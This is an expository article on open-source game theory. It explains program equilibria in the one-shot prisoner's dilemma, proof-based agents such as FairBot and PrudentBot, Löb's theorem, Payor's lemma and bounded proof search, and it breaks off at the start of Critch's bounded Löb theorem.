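# Löbian Cooperation Between Programs, and Whether It Survives Self-Rewriting

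## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma between programs, and Löb's theorem

Open-source game theory studies games between computer programs that read each other's source code before they move. Its best-known result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two programs can cooperate even if they play only once. Each searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, finds one, and cooperates. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 guarantees that the proofs exist.

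Now suppose that one of the two programs can replace itself with a different program after they have read each other's code. Its opponent relied on a proof about the old code. Some replacements preserve cooperation and others end it, so a designer who wants cooperation to last needs a test that can tell them apart before the replacement happens. Few published results address this case, so much of the answer has to come from two older subjects, the game theory of transparent programs and the logic of provability.

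### The dilemma and the program game

Each player either cooperates or defects. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation for both players, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing alone), even though mutual cooperation would give each of them 2 instead of 1. The same holds for any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S, the general condition stated in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Here T goes to a lone defector, R to each of two cooperators, P to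 each of two defectors and S to a lone cooperator.

Anatol Rapoport nonetheless defended cooperation in the 1960s. He argued that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational will reason alike and so make the same move, which leaves them choosing between 2 points each and 1 point each. Douglas Hofstadter later called this superrationality. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) retells the argument and adds that decision theorists dispute it. One problem is that a player who feels sure the other will cooperate still gains a point by defecting, and neither player can check whether the other has decided to defect for the same reason.

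A program is a list of instructions, but it is also a text that another program can read and check. John von Neumann described this double role in the 1940s, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds a game on it. Each player submits a program to a computer, which runs it with access to the other program's text. Each program outputs a move, and the two moves determine the payoffs shown in the table. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use. Each wants the other's space and would rather keep their own.

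Preston McAfee in 1984 and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each found the central example before the idea had its name. McAfee gave it as a formula of recursion theory and Howard as a program in BASIC, according to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with its further formal development.

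To define the concept, write p(q) for the move that program p makes after reading program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the moves are p(q) and q(p), and the table gives the payoffs; call them U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q). The pair (p, q) is a *program equilibrium* if

- no program p′ gives U₁(p′, q) > U₁(p, q), and
- no program q′ gives U₂(p, q′) > U₂(p, q).

This is a Nash equilibrium of the *program game*, in which the players choose programs instead of moves. A program that runs forever never makes a move, so the definition must ensure that programs halt. Tennenholtz does this by using a programming language without loops. Duclaux and colleagues allow only sets of programs in which each program halts when given any other as input.

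The simplest programs ignore their opponent's source code. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program can score more than 1 against DefectBot, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome. But DefectBot does not dominate every other program the way defection dominates cooperation, because a player's choice of program can now affect the opponent's move.

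### CliqueBot

The example that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found now goes by the name of CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (CliqueBot has to refer to its own text, which programmers can arrange by a standard trick called quining. Tennenholtz's version gets by without the trick, because his language lets a program compare the two players' files directly.)

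When two CliqueBots meet, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other program, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so player 1 gets 1 for defecting or 0 for cooperating. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by deviating, and the pair is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation in the one-shot game. CliqueBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program *unexploitable*.

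Tennenholtz extended the construction to a general theorem. It covers any game and any combination of independent, possibly random strategies that gives each player at least their *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to. Every player submits the same program, which plays its owner's part in the combination if all the files match and otherwise punishes whoever deviated. Nobody gains by deviating, so the combination is a program equilibrium. In the dilemma above, the threat point is 1. In an example worked out for this report, player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates three times in four, so player 1 expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 2.25. A deviator gets at most 1, so this unequal arrangement is stable too, and reading source code makes mutual cooperation possible without making it the only stable outcome.

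CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares the programs' texts rather than their behaviour. Suppose one of two copies gains a comment, such as a line with the date, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Both copies still carry out the same instructions, but their texts differ, so each comparison fails, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this kind of reason. This brittleness matters for self-rewriting, because if a CliqueBot corrects a spelling mistake in its own comments, it and its unmodified copies will defect against each other.

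A programmer can loosen the test a little, for example by giving the program a list of acceptable texts, provided that every program on the list would cooperate in return. Nakayama generalises Howard's self-recognising program to one that also recognises programs similar to itself. Barasz and colleagues object that with a list, all the relevant reasoning takes place outside the program, because somebody has to work out beforehand which opponents deserve cooperation. They want a program that can work this out for itself when it meets an opponent it hasn't been told about.

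### Why running the other program fails

The obvious way to learn what an opponent will do is to run it. A program called the simulator runs its opponent with the simulator's own source code as input, then copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, regardless of any comments in their code.

Suppose two simulators, A and B, play each other. To choose its move, A runs B on A's text. Inside that run, B has to choose a move, so it runs A on B's text. That run of A starts another run of B on A's text, and so on forever. Each run waits for the result of the run inside it, so no run ever finishes and neither program moves.

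Programs that simulate each other can use randomness to avoid an endless regress. Each program skips the simulation with some small probability ε and simply cooperates. The nested simulations then stop after about 1/ε levels on average, and the result passes back up to the top level. Levine (2026) describes this approach in *Math for AI Safety*, along with the proof-based one, and Cooper and colleagues study such programs in detail. This work is separate from the research on programs that search for proofs, and its programs need a source of randomness.

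Instead of running the two programs, one can treat them as a pair of equations and look for moves that satisfy both. Van der Hoek and colleagues pursued an approach of this kind. Barasz and colleagues reply that such equations often have several solutions or none. If A cooperates exactly when B does, and B cooperates exactly when A does, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both solutions, and the equations offer no ground for choosing between them. If B instead cooperates exactly when A *defects*, no solution exists.

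Proof differs from both. As Duclaux and colleagues observe, a successful simulation amounts to a proof, by calculation, of what the program does. But other proofs can be shorter. One can prove that a loop will never end without running it forever, and a program that searches through proofs one at a time, up to some maximum length, is certain to stop. It is much less clear whether such a program will find a proof about an opponent that is also searching for proofs. At first sight the regress has only moved, and settling the question requires a little logic.

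### Arithmetic that describes its own proofs

The programs need a formal theory in which to prove things, usually Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the successor operation, addition, multiplication and induction. A PA proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it.

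PA's formulas mention only numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to make numbers stand for other things. Every formula is assigned a code number, and so is every finite list of formulas. Being a correct proof then becomes an arithmetical property, as definite as being prime, although the formula that expresses it is long. Let Proof(p, x) be the formula for "p is the code of a correct PA proof of the formula with code x". The sentence "there is a number p such that Proof(p, x)", with the code of φ in place of x, states that PA has a proof of φ, and is abbreviated □φ. The same technique works for programs. The statement "program p cooperates after reading program q" is about the steps of a calculation, so it can also be translated into arithmetic.

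Everything below depends on distinguishing "PA proves φ" from □φ, which are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA, made from outside it. □φ is a sentence in the language of PA that makes a claim about certain very large numbers, and it can appear as a line in a PA proof. □φ is true exactly when PA proves φ, but PA can't always prove or refute □φ. For some φ that PA does not prove, it also does not prove ¬□φ, the sentence stating that no PA proof of φ exists.

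A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. It is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, written ⊥. A sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are not true. Programs that act on proofs depend on soundness, because it ensures that an opponent will cooperate when PA proves that it will. Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout that their proof system is sound, and nearly every mathematician would accept that PA is sound.

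The sentence ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. Adding it to PA as an axiom gives the theory PA+1. PA+2 adds the further axiom that PA+1 is consistent, written ¬□□⊥, and each later theory in the sequence adds an axiom with one more box. If PA is sound, then each of these axioms is true, so every theory in the sequence is also sound.

Only three facts about □ enter the proof of Löb's theorem. Logicians call them the derivability conditions.

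- **D1.** If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. Given an actual proof, PA can verify it by calculation.
- **D2.** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them into a proof of ψ, and PA can show as much.
- **D3.** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is D1 again, now as a theorem inside PA.

Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, listed five conditions, but his proof of the theorem itself uses just these three, and the other two are used to establish D3.

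### Löb's theorem

Gödel had constructed a sentence that states its own unprovability, and had shown that PA does not prove it, so that the sentence is true. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case. Take a sentence that states that it *is* provable. Does PA prove it? Neither answer looks forced. The sentence might be provable and therefore true, or unprovable and therefore false. Löb answered that PA proves it, and at the suggestion of his paper's referee he stated the result in a more general form:

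> **Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

Löb's theorem answers Henkin's question as a special case. If PA proves that H is equivalent to □H, then it proves □H → H, and so by the theorem it proves H.

The proof needs one more tool, Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property that arithmetic can express, the lemma supplies a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has the property. Here it supplies a sentence ψ that amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives with slightly fewer steps:

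1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by D1 from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), by D2 from line 2.
4. □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ), by D2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □ψ → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □ψ, by D1 from line 9.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

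Lines 1 to 6 hold for any sentence φ and show that a proof of ψ could be turned into a proof of φ. The assumption is used only at line 7, where it allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ. It follows that ψ is a theorem, and therefore that φ is too.

The same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb included in his paper, again at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. If B is true, then what it states holds, so A is true. But that is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The same argument would make every sentence true, including the false ones. PA escapes this because it has "provable" where the paradox has "true". In ordinary speech we can always go from "A is true" to A, but in PA the step from □φ to φ has to be proved separately for each φ, and where PA cannot prove it, the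 argument stops at line 6.

### What follows for consistency

When φ is ⊥, the theorem's assumption becomes □⊥ → ⊥. A sentence that implies a contradiction is false, so this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then it proves a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA+1, which adds PA's consistency as an axiom, is therefore strictly stronger than PA. The argument uses nothing specific to PA, so it also applies to PA+1, PA+2 and so on. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+2 can prove that PA+1 is consistent.

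It also follows that a theory can be consistent without being sound. One example is PA with the added false axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent. If this theory proved a contradiction, then PA alone would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the theory is consistent, but it is unsound because its added axiom is false.

DefectBot illustrates the limitation in a program game. PA proves that DefectBot defects against any given opponent, since this is plain from the code. But PA does not prove that it has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, although PA+1 does, as Barasz and colleagues point out. PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so a proof of that sentence would give PA a contradiction. To prove that no such proof exists, PA would have to prove its own consistency. A program that searches only for PA proofs will therefore miss some facts about what other proof-searching programs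 will fail to find, however long it searches.

### Why the theorem is surprising

Nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Yet a mathematician who trusts PA will agree that *if* PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true. This seems to express only her confidence in PA, not a view about prime numbers. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this implication only if it also proves the conjecture itself. The same holds for every other sentence. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes this as a problem of self-trust, because people believe that whatever PA proves is true, but PA cannot prove this for any sentence that it doesn't also prove.

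This restriction causes the Löbian obstacle, which arises when a program tries to certify in general a successor that relies on the same theory. To do this, the program would have to prove □φ → φ for sentences φ that it has not yet proved.

The theorem can also be used to obtain proofs. To show that PA proves φ, it is enough to show that PA proves φ *on the supposition that a proof of φ exists*. This supposition rarely helps in ordinary mathematics, because whether a proof of Goldbach's conjecture exists makes no difference to the primes. But a program's behaviour can depend on whether a proof exists. FairBot, for example, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, then each FairBot will find the proof it is looking for and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can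 prove this implication from the source code alone.

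## How proof-searching programs come to cooperate

### FairBot

FairBot reads its opponent's source code and searches for a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with it. If such a proof exists, FairBot finds it and cooperates. Otherwise it defects. Write p(q) as before for the move that p makes after reading q, and C and D for the two moves. Then for every opponent X,

> FairBot(X) = C ↔ □(X(FairBot) = C)

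FairBot refers to its own text in this rule, by the same trick that CliqueBot uses.

This FairBot searches proofs of every length, so no computer could run it. If there were no proof to find, the search would go on forever and the program would never defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their programs as formulas of arithmetic, which are true or false whether or not anyone can compute them. This makes the logic easier to follow, because there are no proof lengths to count.

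FairBot's simplest opponents are CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and DefectBot, which never cooperates. PA proves from CooperateBot's code that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it. Because PA is sound, it has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, meaning that no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates with a program X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Since everything PA proves is true, X does cooperate.

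Consistency alone would not be enough. In an example worked out for this report, a FairBot searches for proofs in the theory from the previous section, which adds the false axiom □⊥ to PA. Its opponent searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates only if it finds one. No contradiction exists, so the opponent defects. But the unsound theory proves that a contradiction exists, and therefore that the opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

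### Two FairBots

Suppose that two programmers each write a FairBot, in different programming languages, and the two programs play each other. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the two programs' source code.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" can be extended to a proof of either half.
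4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem from line 4.

PA therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds the half of this result that it needs, and cooperates.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself. Barasz and colleagues reproduced his result with his permission and built a general theory around it. When both players submit the same text, A and B are the same sentence, and Löb's theorem applies directly to □A → A. Barasz and colleagues prefer the two-sentence version because it doesn't depend on the programs being copies. Line 1 uses only the fact that each program cooperates if it finds the right proof, so comments, layout and programming language make no difference. Some FairBots that search for proofs in different theories also cooperate.

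Each FairBot searches the same fixed collection of PA proofs, which contains the proof it needs whether or not the other program ever runs. FairBots therefore do not have to wait for each other, as two simulators would.

A pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and a player who submits a different program could do better only by getting 3. That would require defecting while FairBot cooperates, which can't happen because FairBot is unexploitable.

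### Why they don't both defect

Mutual defection seems to fit the two rules as well as mutual cooperation does, and the rules don't appear to favor either outcome. If both FairBots defect, then A and B are false, PA has no proof of either, and each FairBot defects, as its rule requires.

The story fails because PA does have a proof of A ∧ B. If each program's rule were "cooperate if the other cooperates", mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy the pair of rules, as they did for the equations in the previous section. But FairBot's rule is "cooperate if a *proof* of the other's cooperation exists", and whether PA has a proof of a given sentence is fixed, whichever outcome we assume. FairBot cooperates only if it finds such a proof, and otherwise defects. This requirement, which Barasz and colleagues call a "positive criterion for action", breaks the symmetry between the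 two outcomes.

Duclaux and colleagues study a program with the reverse criterion, called CupodBot, which cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Let A′ and B′ state that the first and second of two CupodBots defect. Then □A′ → B′ and □B′ → A′, so the same five lines prove that both programs defect. Löb's theorem therefore leads both programs to whichever move they make on finding a proof, whether that is cooperation or defection.

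The same paper settles what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot, a problem that Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had left open for programs with a limit on proof length. Exchanging C and D everywhere in FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa. Duclaux and colleagues show that making this exchange in both programs also exchanges the moves they play. FairBot and CupodBot therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must defect, while CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, cooperates and gets 0.

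### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates with X if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The condition about DefectBot screens out programs that cooperate unconditionally. It uses PA+1 because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, and, as the previous section explained, PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists but PA cannot. If PrudentBot used PA for this check too, FairBot would fail it, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot even though FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will.

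PrudentBot's play against the four programs follows from the two conditions.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects here, for the same reason it can prove that FairBot does.

PA proves that **CooperateBot** cooperates with PrudentBot. But CooperateBot also cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1 is sound, so PA+1 does not prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

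Against **FairBot**, PrudentBot's condition about DefectBot holds, and PA can confirm this by checking the PA+1 proof. PrudentBot's choice then depends only on its other condition, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when □(FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot). By FairBot's rule, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot exactly when □(PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot). Two FairBots depend on each other in the same way, and Löb's theorem again implies mutual cooperation.

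When PrudentBot plays against itself, it again passes the check, because PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot. The statement that both copies cooperate is then equivalent to its own provability in PA. Henkin asked about sentences of this kind, and PA proves them, so both copies cooperate.

The row player's payoffs are then:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
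| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable because it never cooperates without a PA proof that its opponent cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues think the word "cooperate" misleads people into seeing FairBot's generosity to CooperateBot as a virtue. They imagine someone with a cold who could go out and infect friends. The virus could have mutated into something worse but predictably didn't, so it has technically "cooperated", yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it. Many things in the world can be described as CooperateBots in this sense. How persuasive the example is depends on what the CooperateBot stands for, but the logic is the same either way.

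The general theory covers *modal agents*, programs whose rules mention their opponents' moves only inside a □. A modal agent must refer to some third program, such as DefectBot, if it is to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose an agent looks only at how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates in return. PA likewise proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the agent. Since the agent has no other information to distinguish the two, it cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

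Modal agents respond only to provable behaviour. If PA proves that two programs make the same move against every opponent, a modal agent treats them alike, no matter how much their source code differs. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a copy of itself that has an extra comment.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best choice against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1. An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program, so PrudentBot's advantage over FairBot depends on which opponents it is likely to meet.

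### Computing the outcome level by level

Each of these results took its own argument. A mechanical method gives all of them, and for modal agents it always gives an answer. It assigns moves at a series of levels, numbered from 0, by two rules:

- At level 0, every sentence that begins with □ is true.
- At level n, □φ is true if φ was true at every lower level, and otherwise it is false.

At each level, a program's rule turns the values of its □ sentences into a move. For two FairBots, this gives:

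| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| Second FairBot | C | C | C | C |

At level 0 both □ sentences are true by the starting rule, so both programs cooperate. At level 1, each FairBot's opponent has cooperated at the only lower level, so both cooperate again, and so on without end. Against DefectBot, FairBot's play changes:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
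| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |

FairBot again cooperates at level 0. But DefectBot defects there, so from level 1 onwards □(DefectBot cooperates) is false and FairBot defects.

Each program's move eventually stops changing from one level to the next, and that final move is the one the program really makes. A □ sentence can change only once, from true to false, because once φ has failed at some level, □φ is false at every level above it. Each rule combines finitely many □ sentences, so nothing changes after finitely many levels.

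The levels also show which theory can prove a result. At level 0 even □⊥ is true, so this level describes an imaginary situation in which PA is inconsistent. PA's consistency, ¬□⊥, is true from level 1 onwards, and the axiom of PA+2, ¬□□⊥, is true from level 2 onwards. PA proves a sentence about these matches if it is true at every level, and PA+n proves it if it is true from level n onwards. FairBot defects against DefectBot only from level 1 onwards, so PA+1 can prove the defection and PA can't. The settled moves are the real ones because PA+n proves any such sentence that is true from level n onwards, and PA+n is sound.

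In this picture, Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction. Suppose □φ → φ is true at every level. At level 0, □φ is true, so φ is true. Then □φ is true at level 1, so φ is true there too, and so on for every higher level. Two FairBots cooperate for the same reason. Every □ sentence is true at level 0, so both cooperate there, which keeps their □ sentences true at every higher level.

PrudentBot's condition about PA+1 needs one adjustment. At level n, "PA+1 proves φ" is true if φ was true at every lower level *except possibly level 0*, because PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent. The condition is therefore automatically true at levels 0 and 1. PrudentBot's moves are:

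| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| against itself | C | C | C | C |

The row for CooperateBot changes to D only at level 2, so proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, the C at level 0 in the row for DefectBot would prevent PA from proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot would defect against its own copies from level 1 onwards.

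The method can also show how a harmless-looking condition destroys cooperation. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBots. The simplest of them cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates *and PA is consistent*. PA is consistent, so the added condition is true and never changes the move that FairBot's rule would give. The match against FairBot, worked out here from their definition, goes as follows:

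| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot | D | C | D | D |

At level 0 PA counts as inconsistent, so WaitFairBot defects. This makes FairBot defect from level 1 on, which makes WaitFairBot defect from level 2 on, so both players end up defecting and get a payoff of 1. WaitFairBot would have cooperated if FairBot had provably cooperated, but FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that WaitFairBot does, and such a proof would have to establish that PA is consistent.

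PrudentBot's proof requirement can also make it reject a potential partner. A reader's comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* proposes a program that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. It acts on □□φ where FairBot acts on □φ. It cooperates with its own copies, and applying soundness twice shows that it is unexploitable. But against DefectBot it cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects only from level 2, so PA+1 does not prove that it defects, and PrudentBot defects against it. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the check would accept it. Barasz and colleagues point out that a stronger theory in this check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable.

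The method rests on GL, the logic of the general laws that □ obeys in PA. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures all of these laws, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of his theorem. Barasz and colleagues only outline the level-by-level method, but two of them wrote a program that used it to check their results. Berns's 2026 library, ModalAgents, verifies the theory of modal agents in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the library covers only searches of unlimited length.

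### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needed a specially constructed sentence ψ, which amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". Neither FairBot mentions ψ, and it has no obvious connection with the game. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured in 2022 that Löb's theorem has a proof without it. James Payor then found a different lemma that does a similar job, and Andrew Critch published it the following year, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023):

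> **Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Assume that PA proves □(□x → x) → x. Then it proves each of these lines:

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither ψ nor D3. Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem, so one could stop there and apply that theorem. Payor's assumption is stronger than Löb's, which allows the last two lines to be elementary.

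The lemma suggests a program, which Payor describes as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Let A be the statement that the program cooperates and B the statement that its opponent does. The program follows the rule A ↔ □(□A → B), so it cooperates exactly when it can prove that *if its own cooperation is provable, then the opponent cooperates*.

Payor's program needs almost no logic to cooperate with FairBot. It searches for a proof of □A → B, which follows directly from FairBot's code. It finds the proof and cooperates, so A is provable, and FairBot cooperates too. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor calls this the cleanest construction for two players that he knows.

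If the opponent is another of Payor's programs, its rule is B ↔ □(□B → A). A proof of A yields a proof of □B → A, so □A implies □(□B → A), which implies B. This again gives □A → B, so the first program cooperates, and the second does too by the same argument.

PA cannot prove that cooperation by one of these programs is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a proof that any particular sentence is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency, which PA cannot do. Readers of Critch's post had worried that such a proof could make a program cooperate, since an implication also holds when its first half is false.

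An argument from the discussion under Critch's post shows that the program is unexploitable. Its rule makes A equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, so by D3, if A is true, then □A and □□A are also true. The rule also gives □(□A → B), which combines with □□A by D2 to give □B. So whenever the program cooperates, PA proves that its opponent does. The converse holds because a proof of B is also a proof of □A → B. Payor's program therefore satisfies FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. An opponent that compares program texts can still treat the two programs differently, for example by cooperating only with one particular FairBot. But with unlimited searches, Payor's program and FairBot make the same move against every modal agent.

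Payor's construction gives a shorter proof of the same cooperation. Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The difference is easiest to see in a group. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates, and suppose each member cooperates if it finds a proof of □E → E. Then □(□E → E) implies E, and Payor's lemma directly gives E for a group of any size.

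Payor had hoped to avoid Löb's theorem, but conceded at the end of his post that the mechanism "really does echo Löb's theorem". He showed there that a closely related program yields a proof of the theorem. That proof uses a sentence X equivalent to □(X → A), which is as self-referential as ψ. The cooperation argument doesn't need an extra sentence of this kind because the program's rule already refers to itself.

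Payor's route may have a further advantage when players have only probable beliefs about each other, since *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) suggests that Payor's lemma will generalise better to probabilities than Löb's theorem. The paper observes that Löb's theorem fits such beliefs badly because someone can be nearly certain that her belief about a claim is accurate while thinking the claim itself unlikely.

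## Cooperation when proof search is bounded

The FairBot of the previous section never makes a move if there is no proof to find. To play on a real computer, FairBot needs a limit on its search, and it is not obvious that cooperation survives this limit.

### FairBot with a budget

Fix a number k, called the budget, and write □[k] φ for the arithmetical sentence stating that PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. FairBotₖ goes through every text of at most k symbols and checks whether it is a PA proof that the opponent X cooperates with FairBotₖ. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise:

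> FairBotₖ(X) = C ↔ □[k] (X(FairBotₖ) = C)

There are only finitely many texts of this length, so the search always ends, but it would take impractically long. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, a budget of 300 allows more than 2³⁰⁰ texts, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Duclaux and colleagues call this program DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"). They therefore work out each match by proving what the programs do, without running them.

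The budget doesn't affect FairBot's safety. Because PA is sound, FairBotₖ is unexploitable however small or large k is.

FairBotₖ cooperates only if a suitable proof fits within its budget, k. For example, a single proof of fixed length shows that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBotₖ for every k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only the few symbols needed to write k. Once k is large enough, the total length is below k, so FairBotₖ cooperates with CooperateBot. If k is very small, FairBotₖ defects against every opponent, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and even that sentence would not fit.

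### A proof about a search of its own length

Let two copies of FairBotₖ play each other, and let p(k) be the sentence "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ". By the program's rule, p(k) is true exactly when it has a proof of at most k symbols. So to cooperate, each copy must find a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs of at most k symbols will succeed.

A proof by direct calculation would not fit in k symbols, because it would have to write out the whole search, which is exponentially longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues mention that a reader might expect mutual defection because FairBotₖ also seems to need a proof that its copy proves that it proves, and so on, which no text of k symbols could hold.

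The argument requires a version of Löb's theorem that counts the symbols in a proof. The ordinary theorem applies only if PA proves □p(k) → p(k), where the proof of p(k) may have any length. The programs' source code guarantees p(k) only if the proof has at most k symbols, since neither program looks at longer ones.

### The bounded theorem

Critch (2016) gave a resource-bounded form of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The journal version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). The theorem concerns a proof system S, which can be thought of as PA. Logarithms are to base 2.

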